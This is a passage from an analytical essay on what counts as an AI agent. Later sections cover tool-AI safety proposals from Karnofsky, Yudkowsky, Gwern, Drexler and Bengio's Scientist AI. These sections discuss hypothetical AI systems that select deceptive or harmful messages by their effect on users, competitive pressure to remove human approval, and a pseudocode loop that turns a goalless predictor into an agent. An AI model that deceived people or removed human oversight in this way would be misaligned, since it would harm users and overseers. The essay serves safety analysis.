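The counterfactual test can count a system that makes only one decision as an agent, as it does with the mouse on the ice. Kenton and colleagues consider this an advantage over an earlier definition by Orseau and colleagues, which calls a system an agent if assuming that it pursues an objective allows a shorter description of its behaviour. When the behaviour is a single choice between left and right, that assumption can hardly shorten the description.

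#### Read-only permissions

A system that can read but not write might search a hundred web pages, follow up what it finds and produce a long report. It plans, acts, observes and repeats, but it doesn't meet the Index's requirement for write access. Someone who wants to know whether the system can work unaided will probably prefer to call it an agent, but someone worried about deleted files has less reason to, because a bad report does harm only if somebody relies on it.

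Permissions are also easier to change than most other parts of a system. Claude Code is read-only by default and asks before it edits a file or runs a command. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* still includes it, evidently because users can grant it the extra permissions. A definition based on default settings would exclude a product that can write whole programs.

#### A model whose user does the acting

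Suppose a user asks a model without tools why a web server keeps crashing. The model replies with a command to try. The user runs it, pastes in the output and gets another command. After 20 rounds, the server works. Every step of the loop has taken place, with the user doing the harness's job.

The system has neither tools nor a loop, so a definition based on its parts excludes it. Both editions of the Index would also exclude it, because the first, *The AI Agent Index*, looked for systems whose actions affect the world with little or no human mediation, and the second requires more than conversation with a user.

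The usual defence of this verdict is that the user can refuse to run a dangerous command. The second edition similarly contrasts chatbots, which often cause harm through people who act on what they read, with agents, which can cause it directly. But the defence only works if the user reads the commands. If one person pastes them in without looking and another clicks "approve" in Claude Code without looking, the commands and the damage could be identical, yet only Claude Code would count as an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises a related concern that approvers may lose interest and approve requests without checking them.

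The result of the counterfactual test depends on what the experimenter records. If the experimenter records the user's actions but not the model's messages, Kenton and colleagues' method will treat the user's actions as the decisions. If the experimenter also records the messages, they may themselves count as decisions, provided the model would give different advice if it knew the commands worked differently.

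### Testing for a capacity

One successful run shows that a system can do something, but a series of failures doesn't show that it can't. Suppose that an assistant manages to plan a whole weekend on 5% of attempts. The probability that a tester who tries 20 times never sees it succeed is

```
0.95^20 = 0.36
```

so more than a third of such testers would conclude that the assistant lacks the capacity. A better-worded request might raise the success rate from 5% to 50%. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, and that increasingly sophisticated harnesses are getting more capability out of the models inside them. How capable a system seems therefore depends partly on how hard somebody has tried to make it perform.

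A defender of capacity-based definitions can reply that a new harness makes a new system, so improvements to the harness don't show that a verdict on the old system was wrong. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a similar approach, in which an independent body would issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The developer would have to justify that limit, and the body would run its own tests. Any change to the specification, such as a new tool for editing a database, could invalidate the certificate.

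This makes the claim much more precise, but users can also change a system. Stein gives the example of a single command that adds a browser-control package to Claude Code. Either the certificate covers everything users might add, which would be very hard to test, or it lapses when a user runs that command. The certificate also has to show that an agent never exceeds its level, but the testing body can't try every possible request.

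Tests are good at revealing what a system can do, but restrictions in its harness are better evidence of what it can't do. If an assistant has no email tool, a tester doesn't need thousands of prompts to find out whether it will send email. The tester does have to check for indirect ways to send it, such as a browser in which the assistant could open a webmail account.

Tests of capacity also need a pass mark. The same essay suggests an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen score, the user starts to help, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and later by giving advice. The agent's level is set by the smallest amount of help with which it reaches the score. Suppose that an agent scores 60% alone, 75% with approvals and 90% with advice:

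| Score required | Help needed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 5 |
| 70% | Approvals | 4 |
| 80% | Advice | 3 |

The agent is the same in every row. Harder tasks would also change the results, which brings back the problem of choosing a mixture of requests. And the procedure partly measures skill, although the essay treats autonomy as a design decision separate from skill.

The Index's threshold of three tool calls is open to a similar objection. When the weather service was down, the assistant made five calls to answer a question about San Francisco, so an assistant with only weather and search tools might meet the threshold. A system that can transfer someone's savings in one call might not. The best reply is that the threshold is meant to be used with the Index's other criteria. The search assistant would still fail the one on write access, and the others exclude many systems that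 can make three calls but do little else.

Any cut-off will also separate some systems that are nearly the same. That matters less for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which used its cut-off to choose products to study, than it might for a law that used one to decide who is fined. If the index left out a borderline case, readers could suggest a correction.

### When almost every assistant qualifies

The first edition of the Index included only systems that were more agentic than ChatGPT-4o. ChatGPT was included a year later, after the criteria had changed and the product had gained features for long research tasks and for acting on websites. If ordinary chat assistants now have tools, run in a loop and have permission to change things, a definition based on capacity will include nearly all of them.

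Calling a product an agent then gives little information about how people use it. In the week of June 2026 that Johnston and colleagues examined, ChatGPT called no external tool in about 78% of turns. Knowing that ChatGPT counts as an agent would do very little to help an employer measure how much work staff are handing over, or a researcher compare agents with ordinary chatbots.

Defenders can reply that the definition covers many systems because the capacity has become common, and that this is no reason to narrow it, just as widespread car ownership is no reason to narrow the meaning of "car". They can also argue that a label is most useful before the system acts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* notes that when a chat product can both answer questions and act on websites, users may not realise which of their requests will have real consequences. A label based on capacity can warn them in advance,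 when one based on behaviour cannot yet be applied.

This is a strong reason to classify systems by capacity when preparing for what they might do. But a warning that appears on almost every assistant is easy to ignore, and it doesn't help anyone choose between them. The Index records 45 pieces of information about each product, including its tools, its range of autonomy levels and the actions that need approval. A company deciding whether to give Claude Code access to its files would learn more from the entry on permissions than from the word "agent".

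## Counting the run, or the system with its prompt, as the agent

Definitions based on capacity or construction give a system a single label by ignoring the request. The opposite approach takes the request into account and changes what the label applies to. "Agentic" might describe a single run, just as "long-distance" describes a call rather than a telephone. It might also describe one user's copy of a system, or a model together with a particular prompt.

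### Runs, instances and prompts

Someone who applies the word "agent" to runs can fully accept the argument from unstructured prompts. The chat assistant's weather run isn't agentic and its repair of auth.ts is, but these verdicts don't conflict because they concern different runs. The sea squirt, which Franklin and Graesser mention as an animal that acts during only part of its life, is a rough precedent. It swims as a larva and later attaches itself to a rock.

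*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* comes close to this view. It defines agent behaviour as goal-directed actions that unfold over time, adapt to feedback and have consequences for the people around the system. But it attributes these actions to an "AI agent system", so it assumes the system is already an agent and only classifies its behaviour. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* studies behavioural episodes, but it also reserves the word "agent" for the system, which must have perception, intent, a way of weighing what matters, constraints and feedback. Reserving the word for the system makes sense because a run consists of actions, and an agent is what performs them. Calling a run "agentic" is therefore easier to defend than calling it an agent.

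In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues define an agent instance as a model and its supporting software, set up for a particular user. Each instance has its own interaction history, memory and list of available tools. The paper compares instances to running copies of a program, which an operating system tracks by number. An instance doesn't need its own hardware, since one machine can process calls for several instances at once.

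The concept of an instance is useful because two users' instances may behave differently and call for different treatment. It helps an investigator work out which agent did something, but it doesn't settle whether an instance is an agent. A definition based on behaviour would still need a rule for combining an instance's runs, though those runs would cover only one user's requests.

In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System*, Irene Weber identifies an agent by its prompt, so a developer could in principle swap the model and keep the same agent. Weber counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response as an agent, with or without tools, so the script that summarises emails every evening contains one. Weber's definition distinguishes agents from each other but hardly separates them from anything else that uses a language model. To account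 for the range of requests, Weber distinguishes "monofunctional" agents, which do one limited job, from "multifunctional" agents, which choose among several, so the chat assistant is multifunctional even while it looks up the weather.

If the agent is the system with its prompt, it matters how much of the prompt counts. Weber includes the instructions, the context and the task, but gives most weight to the instructions. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) distinguishes more sharply between plain requests and "instantiating prompts", which create an agent by describing it, its objectives or its attributes. On this account, "you are a careful travel planner" would create an agent and "what's the weather in Lisbon?" wouldn't, even though a user can type either into the same text box.

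### A weather question that leads to a booking

Suppose that a developer gives the chat assistant tools for booking travel, and a user has this conversation with it:

| Message | What the assistant does | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| "What will the weather be like in Lisbon on Saturday?" | Looks up the forecast | 1 |
| "Book me a weekend there for under €500" | Searches for flights and hotels, replaces a hotel that turns out to be full, and asks whether to pay | 14 |
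| "Yes, go ahead" | Pays for the flight and the hotel | 2 |
| "Will I need an umbrella?" | Answers from the forecast already in the prompt | 0 |

Suppose again that a run is agentic if it includes at least three tool calls. The number of agents then depends on what counts as one:

| What counts as the agent | How many | When each begins |
|---|---|---|
| An agentic run | 1 | With the second message |
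| The user's instance | 1 | When the user first sets up the assistant, perhaps months earlier |
| The model with the developer's instructions | 1, which all users share | When the developer puts the two together |
| The model with one of the user's messages | 4 | With each message |
| The model with the whole prompt | 21 | With each call to the model |

The last figure is so high because the prompt grows after every tool call. If a different prompt makes a different agent, every call to the model creates a new agent. If the model requests one tool at a time, 17 calls to the model produce a tool call and four produce a reply to the user, which makes 21 agents.

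Nobody proposes counting this way, but anyone who counts the conversation and tool results as part of the agent needs a reason not to go that far. Counting only the developer's instructions avoids the problem. But those instructions are in place before any request arrives, so this version in effect classifies the system by how it was built. The user's unstructured prompt, which caused the difficulty, no longer affects the label.

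The number of agents could also rise during a run. Weber describes an arrangement in which a central model splits a task and writes prompts for specialised workers. If the assistant gave the flights to one worker and the hotels to another, there would be two more agents under Weber's account partway through the second message.

Philosophers face a similar counting problem when they ask what, if anything, has a mind when a person talks to a language model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares several answers:

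- On the physical instance view, the individual is a particular piece of hardware running the model for a period of time. Different machines may handle different parts of a conversation, so one conversation can involve several individuals.
- On the virtual instance view, the individual is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. The Lisbon conversation involves one individual, or two if a router sends the booking to a different model.
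- On the thread view, which the philosopher David Chalmers proposed, there is one individual even if the model changes, because each instance takes over the conversation from the last.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers calls these individuals "quasi-agents" and ties them to the memory thread of a conversation. *Where is the Mind?* favours the virtual instance view even when the model changes. If the same model handles the whole Lisbon conversation, there is one individual on both views, and it exists from the weather question onwards. The booking request changes what it does but doesn't create it.

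Agents are harder to count when many AIs are involved. *How to Count AIs* (2026) tells a story in which a group of AIs might be a single agent or 18 separate ones, each with its own tasks and memory. It also asks whether AIs that use different companies' models might act together closely enough to count as one agent.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Some theories make agency relative to an observer, an environment or a set of assumptions. How they classify the chat assistant depends on whether the prompt counts as part of the system.

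Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways a person playing chess against a computer could try to predict its moves. From the physical stance, the player would trace the flow of energy through the machine, which is hopeless in practice except when the machine has a problem such as being unplugged. From the design stance, the player would work through the program's instructions, which was impractical for the best chess programs of the time. From the intentional stance, the player assumes that the computer has certain goals and information and will make the most rational move. Dennett concluded that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of a person trying to explain or predict its behavior. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer and the physical stance when repairing it.

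Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about whether it succeeds are "perfectly objective", so agency isn't simply a matter of taste. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we could already predict that without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

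Dennett also imagines Martian physicists who can predict the stock market particle by particle. They would still miss a real pattern if they didn't notice that a broker can order 500 shares through many different finger movements or sounds, all with the same effect on the market.

Intentional predictions depend on goals, constraints and information. In the Lisbon conversation, the prompt supplies all three: a weekend away, a limit of €500 and the forecast. An observer who knows these can predict that the assistant will look for another hotel when the first is full, without knowing what search it will run. The stance helps much less with the opening question, because anyone who has read the tool descriptions already expects a call to the weather function. If the prompt counts as part of the system, each message creates a new system with its own goal, and the stance is more useful for some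 of these systems than for others.

If the prompt is not part of the agent, the assistant has one standing goal, to do what users ask, and each prompt provides information about what they are asking for. This description covers all four messages, so the verdict is the same for each. It predicts the same actions as the description that includes the prompt in the agent, so predictive success alone can't decide between them. The 1981 essay slightly favours the lasting system, because it requires behaviour that is "reliably and voluminously predictable", and a system that exists for one message produces little behaviour to predict.

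Dennett's discussion of the thermostat also suggests that the prompt belongs outside the agent. With different attachments, the thermostat's simple mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett argues that as a device gets more ways to sense and act, it becomes harder to give it another job without reorganising it. But such a device detects changes in its surroundings and adjusts to them. The chat assistant moves easily from forecasts to hotels, which looks like a counterexample to Dennett's claim if the prompt is part of the mechanism. If the assistant perceives the prompt, it is responding to a change in its surroundings.

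### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A device description gives a rule that connects inputs to outputs. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer starts by treating "agent" and "device" as equally likely, then compares how well each kind of description predicted what the system did:

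```
P(agent | outputs, inputs) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)
```

`M_agent` is the weighted average of the probabilities that the agent descriptions assigned to the observed outputs for those inputs, and `M_device` is the same average for the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions made each move of a triangle depend only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it. The agent descriptions assumed that the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons. The experimenters chose the movements themselves:

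| Movement | More probable description |
|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent |
| To a balloon that is hard to reach, in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent |
| Straight ahead, turning at each wall | Device |
| At random for 100 steps | Device (92%) |

For the straight path to a balloon, the agent descriptions gave the observed moves about 940 times the probability that the device descriptions did.

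The number of steps doesn't decide the result, since a system that goes in circles for 25 steps still looks like a device. A system can even fit an agent description without planning ahead. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network can play well without searching through future moves, and "It wants to win" describes it far more simply than a list of its internal numbers. By this method, a system could count as an agent on a run with fewer than three tool calls.

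In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards another before reaching the first. "Agent" was by far the more probable answer when the agent descriptions allowed the goal to change, but the device descriptions predicted the path better when the agent's goal had to stay fixed. A user who asks the assistant about the weather and then asks it to make a booking changes its goal in a similar way. An observer who assumes that an agent has one fixed goal might therefore classify the assistant as a device because it switched tasks when the user asked.

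Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, so they don't try to determine where its boundary lies. The natural way to apply their formula is to treat the prompt as an input, outside the system. Some invented figures show what follows. If both kinds of description predict weather lookups equally well, the probability of "agent" stays at 50% however many forecasts the user requests. Now suppose that the agent descriptions give each of the 14 tool calls in the booking search twice the probability that the device descriptions do:

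```
M_agent / M_device = 2^14 = 16,384
P(agent) = 16,384 / 16,385 = 0.99994
```

One search is then enough to classify the system as an agent, and later weather questions don't change that. This resembles the rule that a system is an agent if it acts as one on some request, but here the search is only evidence that the system is an agent, not what makes it one.

But suppose that the device descriptions predict weather lookups slightly better, giving each a probability of 0.9 where the agent descriptions give 0.8. A hundred lookups would then outweigh the booking search:

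```
M_agent / M_device = 16,384 × (0.8 / 0.9)^100 = 0.126
P(agent) = 0.126 / 1.126 = 0.11
```

The mixture of requests would affect the verdict again, though an agent description that included the goal of answering whatever users ask would probably remove this effect. If the prompt were inside the system, each message would start a new calculation at 50%. The system with the booking prompt would soon look like an agent, while the system with the weather prompt might stay near 50%.

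### Where the boundary goes

Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, whether a system is an agent depends on its environment. They read Russell and Norvig as requiring only that some suitable environment exists. Franklin and Graesser give the example of a robot that can only sense by sight, which stops being an agent in the dark. If the prompt counts as part of the environment, the chat assistant can likewise stop being an agent when the request changes. The comparison is imperfect, because the robot can't sense anything in the dark, while the assistant keeps its abilities when asked about the weather.

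Their definition also requires an agent to pursue its own agenda, which for software may be a goal that someone else designed into it. In the Lisbon conversation, the assistant's agenda comes from the user's message. The assistant senses the message, which places the message outside the agent, but it also gets its goal from the message, which suggests placing the message inside.

Abel and colleagues treat the boundary as one of the choices that make up a reference frame. They cite Jiang's example of a program that learns by trial and error and processes its observations with a neural network. An observer could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. Jiang showed that important quantities, including the agent's best policy, depend on this choice.

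Whether the prompt counts as part of the assistant also affects whether the assistant is the source of its own actions, another of their conditions for agency. A bird flapping its wings is the source of that movement, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall, because the energy came from the ball and its operator. If the prompt is outside the assistant, the user's message set off the booking, as the ball set off the wall's fall, although the assistant still chose the flights and the hotel. If the prompt is part of the assistant, both the goal and the choices came from within, and the assistant looks more like the bird.

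One could object that drawing a new boundary just picks out a different thing to assess. Abel and colleagues accept that this is a natural conclusion, but reply that their argument also rests on the other three conditions. The objection seems right for unstructured prompts, because a model with a prompt and a model without one are different things, so they can have different labels even if agency isn't relative.

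Abel and colleagues don't say which frame to choose, though they follow Dennett in suggesting that the choice might depend on usefulness for prediction or explanation. Their argument is so far only philosophical, with no formal definition of a frame and no proof. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* looks instead for a feature of the system itself. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing and allows agency only in systems capable of the highest. Any such system has to take in external information through a sensory mechanism, so a user's prompt would presumably be outside the system.

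### When a run begins and ends

Like other behaviour-based labels, a label on a run can be applied only after the relevant behaviour occurs. The booking search doesn't meet the threshold until its third tool call, which is too late for a user deciding whether to connect a payment card. A developer could estimate how likely the next run is to be agentic, but that estimate would describe the system, not the run. The label is more useful for reading logs afterwards, or for a harness that starts requesting approval at the third call, although the first two calls could already have done damage.

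In the Lisbon conversation, the run in which the assistant spends the money isn't agentic, because it includes only two tool calls. If the assistant hadn't taken the safety precaution of stopping to ask permission, it would have made the same purchase at the end of an agentic run of 16 calls.

One could combine the two runs. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a behavioural episode can include waiting and asking, so the search and the payment would probably belong to the same episode. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* would probably count the payment as agent behaviour too, because it belongs to an unfolding task. By the same reasoning, the weather lookup at the start might also count if the user was already choosing a destination. The lookup could then become agent behaviour retroactively when the user decided to book, although nothing about it had changed.

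These boundaries are partly conventional, but the problem is manageable. Historians can disagree about when a war began and still agree that it took place. A researcher comparing two systems can state when a run ends and apply the same rule to both.

### Who answers for a finished run

Once the payment run is over, only its log and its effects remain. A user whose assistant booked the wrong hotel needs to complain to a person or organisation that outlasts the run. Despite its focus on episodes, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* assigns responsibility to such lasting parties. As long as the system has a mandate to act for someone, that person or organisation answers for its behaviour. Otherwise, the owner, who keeps the system running and can shut it down, is responsible. These may be different parties. For example, a company may operate an assistant that a customer has authorised to book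 travel. The customer can withdraw that authority, and the company can switch the assistant off.

A defender of labels for runs can accept all this, because a run can have the label even if a person or company is responsible for it. For example, "speeding" describes a journey, but the driver pays the fine. Chan and colleagues use licence plates, which link cars to drivers, to explain what they call identity binding. This means verifying a person's or company's identity and linking it to an agent, an instance or particular actions. The link could therefore cover a single hotel payment, and only authorised parties would need access to the person's identity.

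*How to Count AIs* calls the connection between an AI's actions and a human principal "thin" identity, and warns that without a way to distinguish AIs, one AI's action might count against another's principal. Numbering each run might be enough for the Lisbon booking. Counting by instance is more convenient when a problem develops over several runs, because an instance keeps the user's history and memory together.

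### Whether there is a lasting agent at all

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that these agents lack a stable identity, which is a problem for any account that relies on a lasting agent. They set four conditions that something has to meet before it can be an agent of any kind:

- Identifiability: an observer can distinguish it from its surroundings and from other agents.
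- Continuity: it remains the same agent while it is running.
- Persistence: it remains the same agent from one session to the next.
- Consistency: its descriptions and actions don't contradict one another.

Perrier and Bennett give four reasons why language models make these conditions hard to meet. A model keeps no record between calls, it can respond differently to the same prompt, and a small change in wording can greatly change what it does. It also receives input about the world only as tokens, which may leave out information.

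In their view, memory and tools reduce these problems without removing them. The model's output may still contradict its stored notes. What appear to be two agents can also share a model and part of a memory store, so it may be unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one. Tool calls leave a clearer record, but the same instruction may lead to a different call next time.

The objection still applies when a single run, rather than something that lasts across runs, counts as the agent. When a model without memory or tools answers a single prompt, the only evidence is one query and one output. Perrier and Bennett argue that an observer can't use that evidence to distinguish an agent from the model, the prompt or the environment that the text describes.

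They acknowledge that other agents also vary, but reply that people persist however others describe them and that corporations persist through reliable legal practices, whereas a language model agent has nothing comparable to establish its identity. The comparison with corporations may weaken their argument, because a provider can give an assistant an account number, a version history, fixed permissions and a log, none of which depends on what the model writes. These practices can establish that the user is dealing with the same instance on Monday as on Saturday, though they don't guarantee that it will behave the same way.

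Perrier and Bennett have a stronger case about stable goals and behaviour. They accept that the extent of the problem is largely an empirical question. The problem may matter little for some uses, they say, but a great deal for complex, high-stakes plans. They propose measuring how stable an agent's identity is before, during and after deployment.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) offers early evidence that agents keep to a persona robustly when the surrounding system anchors it. Without that anchor, the conversation history could either sustain the persona or destabilise it, and a conversation could seem to recover even though the agent's identity had not.

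The researchers also found identity hard to measure. Under their original scheme, every coder found a difference between anchored and unanchored agents, but individual coders classed anywhere from 6 to all 17 of the anchored replies as identifying with the persona. Coders did not consistently separate identifying as the persona from claiming a dual identity, since anchored agents typically claimed the persona while also acknowledging the underlying model.

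The finding gives some support to counting the developer's lasting set-up as part of the agent and the conversation as outside it. But a persona is only one kind of identity, and an assistant that stopped using its assigned name could still book the right hotel.

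## Whether a system can be built to remain a tool

Some proposals for making advanced AI safe assume that developers can choose to build tools instead of agents. A system that takes unstructured prompts may act as a tool for one request and as an agent for the next, so a developer who wants it to remain a tool has to rely on something that requests can't change. Designs proposed since 2012 to meet this need include a program that only displays its results, a service with one bounded job, and a predictor without goals.

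### Karnofsky's map software

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that wanted any future superintelligent AI to have goals compatible with human values. One objection was that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The software has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to maximise anything.

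In simplified form, Karnofsky's tool and agent share their first step:

```
tool:   1. work out which action A would maximise P
        2. show A to the user, with its likely effects and the alternatives

agent:  1. work out which action A would maximise P
        2. carry out A
```

The argument assumes that programmers can separate calculation from execution. Karnofsky thought this was true of most or all modern software and, with less confidence, of intelligence in general. The argument also assumes that a program that only displays its results has no motive to deceive. If both assumptions hold, a very intelligent tool could be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

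For Karnofsky, being a tool is a property of the code, specifically of its second step. Some programs can run as either a tool or an agent, and a programmer chooses the mode in advance. IBM's Watson, for example, gave its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also just list its best candidates with their scores.

The chat assistant with booking tools acts as a tool or an agent depending on the request. With the same code, it answers "Which flight to Lisbon is cheapest?" by displaying a result and "book the cheapest flight to Lisbon" by making a purchase. If the developer removes the booking function and every other function that changes things, every request ends with a display, however many searches the assistant runs first. Karnofsky also allowed a tool to collect data through a predetermined set of safe, simple actions, which would include a weather lookup. This definition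 works better for unstructured prompts than behaviour-based ones do, because it doesn't depend on the number of steps.

The safety of such a tool still depends on the person who reads the display. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, one to cure all diseases and one to kill everyone. Most people would reject the second plan if the display described it plainly, but a long technical plan could have an equally bad result that no reader notices.

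### Yudkowsky on choosing what to display

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered later that year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, arguing that the display step hides much of the difficulty. A route is easy to show on a map, but if the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is an unreadable tree of billions of possible continuations. A system that plans at this level needs some rule for selecting a short explanation from a huge number of possible ones.

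Yudkowsky argued that the obvious rules for choosing what a system says can go wrong. A system that selects whatever message leads to the best outcome may select a false one, and a system that selects predictions for their accuracy may favour those that come true because somebody hears them. In an example from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky argued that "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" is an English sentence that doesn't specify a design, but he didn't claim that any particular failure was certain.

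This argument assumes that the system selects its messages partly by their effect on the user, a premise Karnofsky rejected. A program that prints the ten highest-scoring routes doesn't do that. But both writers were discussing a system whose design fixes how it selects messages. When a system accepts unstructured prompts, the user can change how it selects them. A user who writes "What are the risks of this operation?" is asking for accuracy, while one who writes "write whatever will persuade my father to have this operation" is asking for a message selected by its effect on the reader. A language model can attempt both without any tools.

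Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally works by advising people. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without human approval, but people overlook this software because they notice only the programs that ask for their input.

### Gwern on the pressure to remove the person

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that even if people can build tools, they won't be content with them. One reason is speed. Suppose that a person's approval takes up half the time needed for each decision. If the software becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

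```
1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / s)
```

which is 1.8 when s is 10 and never reaches 2, however fast the software becomes. A competitor who dispenses with approval has no such ceiling. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where players consult chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern reports, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

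Gwern's other reason is that agents should learn better, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to compute. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by answering and taking no other action. Gwern calls this a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The chat assistant fits this picture well, since it can act but sometimes only answers. Gwern mostly describes tools and agents as rival products, with users abandoning one for the other, but users don't have to switch when a single product does both. A user tired of copying flight details into a booking form can type "book it for me". The rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users is consistent with Gwern's prediction, although those users may also have learned which tasks it does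 reliably.

Even Google Maps is a less clear example of a tool than it first appears. The software only displays routes, but Gwern points out that its directions matter because drivers follow them, and that when enough drivers do, the traffic changes and can get worse.

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, "in which agency is optional". The main example is translation, a task that ends once the system has turned one text into another. A translation system might benefit from superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but training it for quality and efficiency would direct all that knowledge towards translating. Drexler assumes that developers can give each service a bounded task, that broad knowledge doesn't by itself produce long-term strategy, and that many such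 services together can do whatever people would want from a general agent.

Drexler also answers both of the earlier objections to tools. Advice can be optimised for the results of following it without being optimised to make people follow it, a distinction that Yudkowsky's examples blur. On competition, he accepts that speed favours handing quick tactical decisions to AI systems, but argues that quality matters more than speed in strategy. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and senior people will probably want to keep their authority.

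"Tool" here describes a service, and the service's task limits what it does. A translation service accepts any text, but only as material to translate. If someone enters "book me a flight to Lisbon" into an English-to-Portuguese translator, it should return that sentence in Portuguese. Free-form input therefore makes a system's behaviour open-ended only if the system treats the input as a request.

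A chat assistant treats an instruction in its input as a request. It may translate a letter and then plan a holiday, so each run may be bounded even though the system is not. Drexler expected broad ability to come from coordinating many narrower systems, but today's assistants get much of it from one model. A developer can still turn such a model into something like a bounded translation service by fixing its instructions and removing its tools, provided the model keeps translating when the text tells it to do something else.

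Drexler didn't claim that services would stay separate from agents. Services can develop task-oriented agents, and he lists help with building dangerous agents among the risks.

### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system they call Scientist AI, which has two parts. The world model generates theories that could explain the available data and weights them by how simple they are and how well they fit. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct, averaging over the theories. Given the question "Will it rain in Lisbon on Saturday?" and the answer "yes", it might output 0.3.

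Their case for calling this non-agentic rests on three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions available to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent.
- Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the world to another, as a chess program prefers winning.
- Intelligence covers knowledge, learning and reasoning.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals, and affordances to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of it. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but have no goals and almost no affordances beyond reporting probabilities.

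Their discussion of goals already allows for the effect of the request. Like janus, they hold that a model trained only to predict text has no goal of its own, but that someone can make it pursue a goal by writing that goal into the prompt. The model's output is then a sample of what a person with that goal would probably have written.

### Turning the predictor into part of an agent

In 2012, readers raised this problem in the discussion under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. One wrote, "Tools can be used to build agents." Another parodied Karnofsky's tool as a program that receives the goal "peace on earth", reports the best plan, and invites the user to press Enter.

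Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could do the same to Scientist AI, on purpose or by accident. The user would need an ordinary program that repeatedly asks what to do to achieve a goal, carries out the answers and includes what happened in the next question. It might look like this:

```
notes = what is known at the start
while the goal has not been reached:
    for each available action A:
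        p(A) = predictor("Given these notes, will doing A lead to the goal?")
    result = carry out the action with the highest p(A)
    notes = notes + action + result
```

Suppose that the goal is a weekend in Lisbon for under €500. With invented probabilities, a run could go as follows:

| Round | The predictor's answers | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book the €180 flight: 0.80. Wait for a cheaper one: 0.50 | Books the flight | €320 left |
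| 2 | Hotel A, €290: 0.95. Hotel B, €310: 0.90. Hotel C, €340: 0 | Tries hotel A | Full |
| 3 | Hotel B: 0.85. Hotel C: 0 | Books hotel B | Goal reached, at €490 |

The combination acts as an agent because it takes several steps towards a goal and adjusts when a hotel is full. The predictor has only answered questions. The goal is in the wording of the questions, the memory is in the notes, and the ability to book things is in the program. If a programmer changes "highest" to "lowest", the predictor's answers are just as honest, but the program now uses them to plan the worst weekend it can.

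This is the agentic loop again, with a predictor in place of the language model. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to answer each query with no memory of earlier ones, so that it can't build up knowledge of its own situation. But the notes in each question supply that memory, just as the earlier conversation does in a language model's prompt.

The predictor's main intended use, scientific research, is similar. The predictor would weigh theories, and a related generator would suggest the experiments most likely to decide between them. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat, with the goal of reducing uncertainty. People could refuse a dangerous experiment, and the proposal also includes an automatic check for dangerous experiments. Gwern's argument about speed still applies, because a laboratory that let a robot run each suggested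 experiment would finish sooner.

### The proposed safeguards

Most of the safeguards are meant to stop the predictor from acquiring goals. Its training objective depends on a fixed dataset, not on events in the world, so training never rewards it for influencing them. The preference for simple theories also counts against hidden agendas. A theory that needs 10 extra bits to encode one starts out 2^10, or 1,024, times less probable.

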